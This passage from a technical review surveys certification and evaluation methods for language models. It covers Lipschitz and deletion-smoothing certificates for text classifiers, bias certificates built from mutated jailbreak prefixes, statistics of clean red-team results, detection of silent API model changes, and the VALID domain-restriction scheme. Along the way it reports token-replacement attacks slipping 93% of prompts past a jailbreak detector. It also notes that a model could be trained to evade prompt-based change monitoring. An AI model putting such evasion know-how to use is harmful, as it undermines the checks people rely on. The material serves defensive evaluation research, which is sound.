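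The radii are tiny relative to real edits. Thapliyal compared them with distances between word embeddings and found that a shift of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it, while a shift of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms. So at the smallest radius, the certified region around a comment will often contain no other comment. Larger radii fail because the scores are so close to zero. Correctly classified toxic comments score 0.14 on average, and at δ = 0.001 most comments' scores can already move by 0.11 to 0.18.

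Thapliyal also built a larger detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The certificate doesn't extend to this detector, but attacks on it show that resisting small shifts in the embeddings is little evidence of resisting edits to the text. An attack that moved the embeddings continuously lowered the average score of 20 harmful prompts from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still caught every prompt. An attack that replaced whole tokens got 93% of 30 prompts past the detector in at most ten steps. When the attacker could read the weights, all 30 got through.

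A plain linear classifier on the average embedding detected jailbreaks at least as well as the more complex detector. The linear classifier can also be certified, although Thapliyal argues for the more complex detector on the grounds that only it can be. If every number in every embedding shifts by at most δ, a linear score of their average changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights, and this bound is the certificate.

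### A Lipschitz constant per edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues work with the texts themselves and limit how much the margin can change per character edit. Their classifier maps each character to a vector and passes the sequence through convolutional layers, which compute each output vector from a window of neighbouring input vectors. It then sums the resulting vectors and computes the class scores from the total.

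Multiplying the layers' constants requires a distance that also works inside the network, where the sequences consist of arbitrary vectors. The method therefore uses the ERP distance, which is the smallest total penalty for turning one sequence into another. The penalty for inserting or deleting a vector is its length, and the penalty for replacing one vector with another is the distance between them. If each vector is a single number, the distance from (3, 5) to (3, 1, 4) is 2, because inserting the 1 adds 1 and replacing 5 with 4 adds 1.

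Each part of the network then has a simple bound:

- One character edit moves the sequence of character vectors by at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- In a convolutional layer with a window of q positions, each input vector contributes to q outputs through q different weight matrices. The layer's constant is at most the sum of the norms of these matrices.
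- ReLU units have a constant of 1, and so does adding up the positions, since an inserted vector changes the total by at most its own length.
- For the margin between two classes, the last layer's constant is the norm of the difference between their weight vectors.

The product G limits how much the margin can change per edit. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the certified radius, which is the label radius measured in whole edits. If the constants of the three weighted parts are 2, 3 and 0.5, then G is 3, and a margin of 7 certifies the label against any two edits. Computing the margin, and so the certificate, takes only one run of the model.

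Ordinary training makes G too large for this. On sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), one ordinary network was 87% accurate and had a G of about 129, and none of its predictions could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. In the same comparison, accuracy fell to 67%, and 7% of the sentences were both correctly classified and certified against one edit.

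Their main experiments used better training settings and networks with one convolutional layer and a window of 5 or 10 characters. They measured vector length in three ways, and the table gives the one with the highest certified share for one edit. The third column comes from testing every text one edit away.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Correct after any one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
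|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles only) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On AG-News, testing every neighbour took 29 seconds per text, because a text can have up to 85,686 of them. The Lipschitz certificate took a hundredth of a second but failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. For one edit, testing every neighbour gives a better answer if there is time to do it. The certificate becomes useful at two edits, where Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that there were too many neighbours to test.

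The method doesn't cover transformers, both because of the problem with attention and because most transformers read tokens that contain several characters. Editing one character can change how the text splits into tokens.

### Voting on texts with missing words

CERT-ED uses randomized smoothing, a general technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input and needs no analysis of the network. It deletes each word of a text with probability p, labels what remains with an ordinary classifier, and repeats this many times. It then returns the most common label.

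The certificate comes from comparing two texts that are r edits apart. Whenever the random deletion removes all the edited words, the same words remain in both cases, so the classifier gives the same vote. This happens with probability p^r, so the share of votes for any label differs by at most 1 − p^r between the two texts. If the winning label leads the runner-up by g, it stays ahead as long as

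2(1 − p^r) < g.

With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and a lead of 0.4, no two edits can change the label. The lead is at most 1, so the radius at this rate is at most six edits. Raising p to 0.95 increases the maximum to 13, but then the classifier receives only about one word in twenty.

Since 1 − p^r is at most r(1 − p), each vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1 − p per edit for any classifier. The method therefore works with transformers, and Huang and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. Calculating the exact shares would require trying every pattern of deletions, so they estimate the shares from 4,000 samples per text, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

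| Dataset | Deletion rate | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius, in words | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

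For spam and unreliable news, at least half of the texts reach the largest possible radius, so the deletion rate limits their radius. Long texts can tolerate a higher rate, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with the length of the text. A rule that keeps about 25 words deletes 75% of a 100-word text and 97.5% of a 1,000-word text, which raises the largest possible radius for substitutions from 2 words to 27.

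The proof becomes harder because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length, and therefore the deletion rate. AdaptDel has to check each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions separately. Across four datasets, it raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with fixed-rate methods. The median number of texts inside a certified neighbourhood grew by a factor of up to 10^30.

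On AG-News, deletion gives better results than the Lipschitz network. One character edit is at most two word edits, since inserting a space replaces one word with two. A radius of two words therefore covers every one-character edit, and CERT-ED reaches that radius on at least half of the texts, with 93% accuracy. The Lipschitz network certifies 39% of the texts against one character edit, with 75% accuracy. But its certificates hold with certainty and need one run of a small network instead of thousands of runs of a large one.

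A larger radius isn't always better, because a label certified against one word edit has to stay the same even when the edit removes a "not" and reverses the opinion. Sentiment often depends on a single word, which may be why film reviews lost the most accuracy and gained a median radius of only two words.

### Texts near the boundary, and the total count

Each of these certificates covers a region around one tested text, and the region shrinks as the text's margin shrinks. A label radius measured in whole edits reaches zero while the margin is still positive. For example, a margin of 0.9 with a constant of 1 and any lead below 0.2 with a deletion rate of 90% both certify only the tested text. An embedding certificate still has a positive radius for such texts, but its region may contain no other text.

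Certifying a whole region of texts by covering it with these neighbourhoods is still infeasible. Suppose a specification caps the vote share for some label at 0.8, and every test gives at most 0.5, which leaves a slack of 0.3. Deleting 90% of the tokens limits the change in the share to 0.1 per edit. The covering count for 20-token texts used the same limit and slack, and it came to at least 7 × 10^76 tests.

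A deletion rate of 99% would reduce the count to one test, since replacing all 20 tokens could then change the share by at most 0.18. But in 82% of the votes, the classifier would be labelling an empty text.

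## What finite tests can establish for text

Some claims about language models can be established without defining a distance between texts. A tester can bound how often a model fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution, or detect that a model has changed since an earlier date. A designer can also build a system so that its outputs stay within set limits whatever the prompt.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

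A mass certificate works for text as well as for images, once the tester has chosen a distribution of prompts.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, use this approach to measure bias. They start with a pair of prompts that differ only in the demographic group mentioned, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. A program adds the same random prefix to both, and a detector compares the model's two answers. The certificate gives a range for the probability that a random prefix leads to an unbiased pair of answers. The prefixes come from one of these distributions:

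- A random prefix is a string of fixed length whose tokens the program picks uniformly from the vocabulary.
- A mixture prefix starts from a well-known jailbreak. The program inserts instructions from other jailbreaks at random and occasionally replaces a token with a random one.
- A soft prefix adds random noise to the embeddings of the jailbreak, which requires access to the model's internals.

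To calculate the range, they draw n prefixes, count the number of unbiased results, k, and compute the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval from 1934. For 95% confidence, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more unbiased results would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. If 35 of 50 results are unbiased, the interval runs from 55% to 82%. If all 50 are, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%.

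Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 samples per certificate, and each certificate typically took one or two minutes. The table gives gender bias results for some of the models they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024. The last column gives the average limits over 250 pairs of prompts.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Certified range, mixture prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
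| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |

A fixed test set would have missed GPT-4's weakness, because the original jailbreak almost never produced biased answers but altered versions sometimes did. With random prefixes, each of the nine tested models had an average lower limit of 92% or 93% on its rate of unbiased answers. That is close to the best result 50 samples can give, and it still allows bias on up to 7% of prefixes. A lower limit of 99% requires 368 samples, all unbiased.

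Each certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so about 12 of the 250 could be wrong. A tester who wants 95% confidence that all 250 are correct can divide the 5% by 250, which lowers the best possible limit from 92.9% to 83%.

The random-prefix distribution includes every jailbreak of the chosen length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular 20-token jailbreak has a probability of about 10^−94. A model can therefore get the best possible certificate for random prefixes and still give biased answers whenever that jailbreak appears.

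The certificate also depends on the detector, and drawing more samples doesn't correct the detector's errors. The gender-bias detector agreed with human judges in 76% of cases and counted refusals as unbiased. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which certifies how reliably AI agents choose between software tools, pools 1,000 trials. This keeps the sampling error to at most about 3 percentage points, but correcting the automated judge's mistakes could move some of the limits by up to 5 points.

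### Questions generated from a graph

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, certify how often a model correctly answers questions about a supplied text. They generate the prompts from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities, each with several names and a descriptive paragraph, and whose links are named relations. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the procedure:

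1. Pick a random path or small group of linked entities in the graph.
2. Turn it into a question with a random template and random choices among the entities' names. The answer is the last entity.
3. Collect the paragraphs about all these entities. Add paragraphs about distractors, which are entities that the same relations reach but that lead away from the answer.
4. Shuffle the paragraphs and put the question after them.
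5. Count the model's response as correct if it gives any of the last entity's names.

This study uses nine question templates for a medical graph, including one that asks which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. It also uses 50 further distributions built from a graph based on Wikipedia, each around a fixed starting point. It computes the same Clopper–Pearson interval as the bias study. Larger models answered more questions correctly, and distractors and shuffling consistently lowered performance.

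The procedure isn't designed to give a worst-case certificate, because a tester can easily construct a prompt on which a language model fails. It can generate new prompts from templates for every test, so a model can't pass by memorising a published test set. But the certificate doesn't cover the questions real users write, because those don't come from templates.

### What a clean red-team evaluation proves

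Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output, often with a fixed list of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result, with no harmful outputs, should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose the model's harm rate is either p or half of p. A model with the higher rate is less likely to pass n independent tests, so a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

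((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

For a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean tests halve the odds. For a rate of 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, multiplies the odds by only 0.77.

Kaur's two theorems apply this formula to a laboratory that can run at most N tests and wants a clean result to reduce the odds by a factor F. The first theorem guarantees that N or fewer clean tests are enough if the harm rate is above a threshold of about 2 ln(F)/N, and the second proves that no number of tests up to N is enough if the rate is below it. With 100,000 tests and F = 2, the threshold is about one harmful output in 72,000.

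The table gives the number of clean tests needed for each harm rate. The last column follows the formula ln(1/δ)/p for random tests.

| Harm rate, p | To halve the odds | To divide the odds by 100 | For at most a 5% chance that a model with rate p passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

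Kaur compares eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a harm rate of 1%, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. For a rate of 0.001%, the suites would need to be about 140 to 1,200 times larger. Kaur compares only their size, since they measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test.

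Comparing two models takes more tests than bounding the harm rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model.

These counts assume independent tests, but suites often contain many variants of the same prompt. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed to certify a harm rate below 1%.

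A skilled attacker can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean prompts give at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, because the attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. A high success rate alone doesn't make a campaign informative, because if it succeeds equally often against unsafe and acceptable models, its failure isn't evidence either way. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unsafe models by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability.

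A clean result bounds the harm rate only for the distribution of the test prompts. In Kaur's measurements, prompts from AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble real attacks. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that if a random test sample is unlikely to include contexts common in deployment, no method that observes only outputs can reliably estimate every model's deployment risk.

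### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

People who use a language model through a provider's servers can't see whether the provider has replaced or compressed it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect such changes with prompts at the decision boundary. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the highest. If two tokens lead and the margin between their scores is m, the first has probability

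1/(1 + e^(−m/T)).

Suppose T is 0.01 and a change to the model raises the margin by 0.05. If the tokens were tied before the change, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 99.3%, which a few samples can reveal. If the margin was already 1, the first token is practically certain both before and after the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how many samples it takes to detect a small change. With two leading tokens, the square of this ratio is

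q(1 − q) · (Δm/T)²,

where q is the first token's probability and Δm is the change in the margin. At a tie, q(1 − q) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token leads, q(1 − q) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero.

The B3IT method finds suitable prompts by trial and error. It sends each short random prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keeps the prompts that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are exactly tied, three samples have a 75% chance of including both. Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but computers round the tokens' scores, and a model's calculations can vary slightly from run to run. In nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, between 0.5% and 6% of 20,000 prompts qualified.

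The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three samples per prompt and compares their first tokens with the reference. After a change, the model usually outputs only one of the tied tokens. An unchanged model also gives the same token in all three samples for a given prompt a quarter of the time, so testing a single prompt would cause many false alarms. With an unchanged model, all five prompts do this in only about one check in a thousand.

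In the main experiment, Chauvin and colleagues altered the nine models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and priced hourly checks at the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. B3IT reached 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that sees only output tokens reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, so B3IT was about 30 times cheaper. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change to a model was a single training step on one example.

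They also found near-ties on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tested, each a particular model from a particular provider. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model.

### Why an unchanged tie proves little

A detected change is strong evidence that the model differs, but finding no change doesn't bound the deviation at any other prompt. Testing at a tie reveals small shifts in the margin there, but the shift may be much larger elsewhere. For example, a provider could add an instruction that takes effect only when a prompt mentions a certain company. If none of the five monitored prompts mentions it, their results would stay the same, while answers about that company could change completely.

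The theorem also does not cover changes that move the tied tokens' scores by the same amount. Random changes to the weights almost never do this, but someone who knows the monitored prompts could train a model to do it. To bound how many of a user's prompts a change affects, the tester would have to draw prompts from that user's distribution, as for any mass certificate.

### Estimating the margin between whole responses

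Near-ties between first tokens form only part of a language model's decision boundary. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses complete responses, defining the boundary as the set of prompts whose two most probable responses are equally probable. The decision potential is the squared difference between the log-probabilities of those two responses, so it is zero exactly on the boundary. Calculating it directly is infeasible because a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens can produce about 10^169,790 different responses of 32,768 tokens.

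Their approximation samples K responses to a prompt and compares the two most probable of them. The result is exact if the sample contains the two most probable responses overall. If each has a probability of at least 1%, 369 samples include both with 95% confidence. The required number is inversely proportional to the probability, and any particular long response is usually very improbable. If each had a probability of one in ten billion, the tester would need about 37 billion samples.

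Liang and colleagues also derive an error bound that shrinks as 1/√K but is proportional to the square of the spread in log-probability among the sampled responses. In their experiments, 10,000 samples kept the error below 64 with 90% confidence. That is a large error. The potential is a squared difference in log-probability, so a prompt exactly on the boundary could appear to have one response e^8 (about 3,000) times as probable as the next. They measured these errors against estimates from 20,000 samples because computing the true values is infeasible.

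Each error bound covers one fixed prompt. Liang and colleagues draw the potential as a surface over many prompts to compare models before and after safety training. They draw similar maps for models trained to forget a text, and in those they interpolate between the tested prompts. The error bounds don't cover the interpolated parts. Extending the bounds to untested prompts would require a limit on how fast the potential changes from one text to another.

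### A limit for every prompt by construction

A designer can limit a system's output for all prompts without testing any of them. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as medicine. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model with a small guide model trained only on text about that topic. The capable model produces response y to prompt x with probability P(y|x). The guide assigns y a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. The system works as follows:

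1. Sample a response y from the capable model.
2. Return it if P(y|x) is at most c^|y| · G(y), where |y| is the number of tokens in y and c is a constant chosen in advance.
3. Otherwise try again, up to M attempts in total, and then refuse to answer.

For every prompt x, the probability that the system returns y is at most

M · c^|y| · G(y).

If P(y|x) is above the limit in step 2, the system never returns y. Otherwise, each of the at most M attempts produces y with probability no higher than that limit. An attacker can raise P(y|x) by changing the prompt, but this does not change G(y), so the argument needs no Lipschitz constant or cover.

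Suppose the capable model gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 if the response is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. The ratio of the model's probability to the guide's is then 2 per token for an on-topic response and 10 for an off-topic one, so c = 5 accepts the former and rejects the latter. With one attempt, the probability of any particular 20-token off-topic response of this kind is at most (5 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−26, for any prompt.

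This bound applies to each response separately, not to all off-topic responses together. Summing it over all off-topic responses of 20 tokens gives 5^20, about 10^14, times the guide's total probability of producing such a response. The sum is useful only if that probability is far below 10^−14, which would have to be proved separately.

Emde and colleagues regard the full sum as intractable and instead report the largest bound over a test set of off-topic responses. Their certificate therefore covers all prompts but only a sample of responses. They suggest a limit of about 10^−9 for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. That limit is about right for a single forbidden response, but if 1,000 forbidden responses each had a probability of 10^−9, the service could return about 300 of them a year.

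Tests of VALID covered Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With the threshold set to reject 10% of on-topic test responses, 95% of off-topic responses in each domain had a bound below 10^−10. The medical system combined an 8-billion-parameter model with a 184-million-parameter guide. The table shows its score on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark. An item counts only if the model answers correctly and VALID accepts the correct written answer.

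| Largest bound on the off-topic test responses | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

At a bound of 10^−5, the system wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic responses. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

Because the guide doesn't see the prompt, it can accept a response that fits the topic but not the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. VALID can make a medical chatbot extremely unlikely to produce a particular explanation of tax fraud, but it offers little protection against wrong medical advice.
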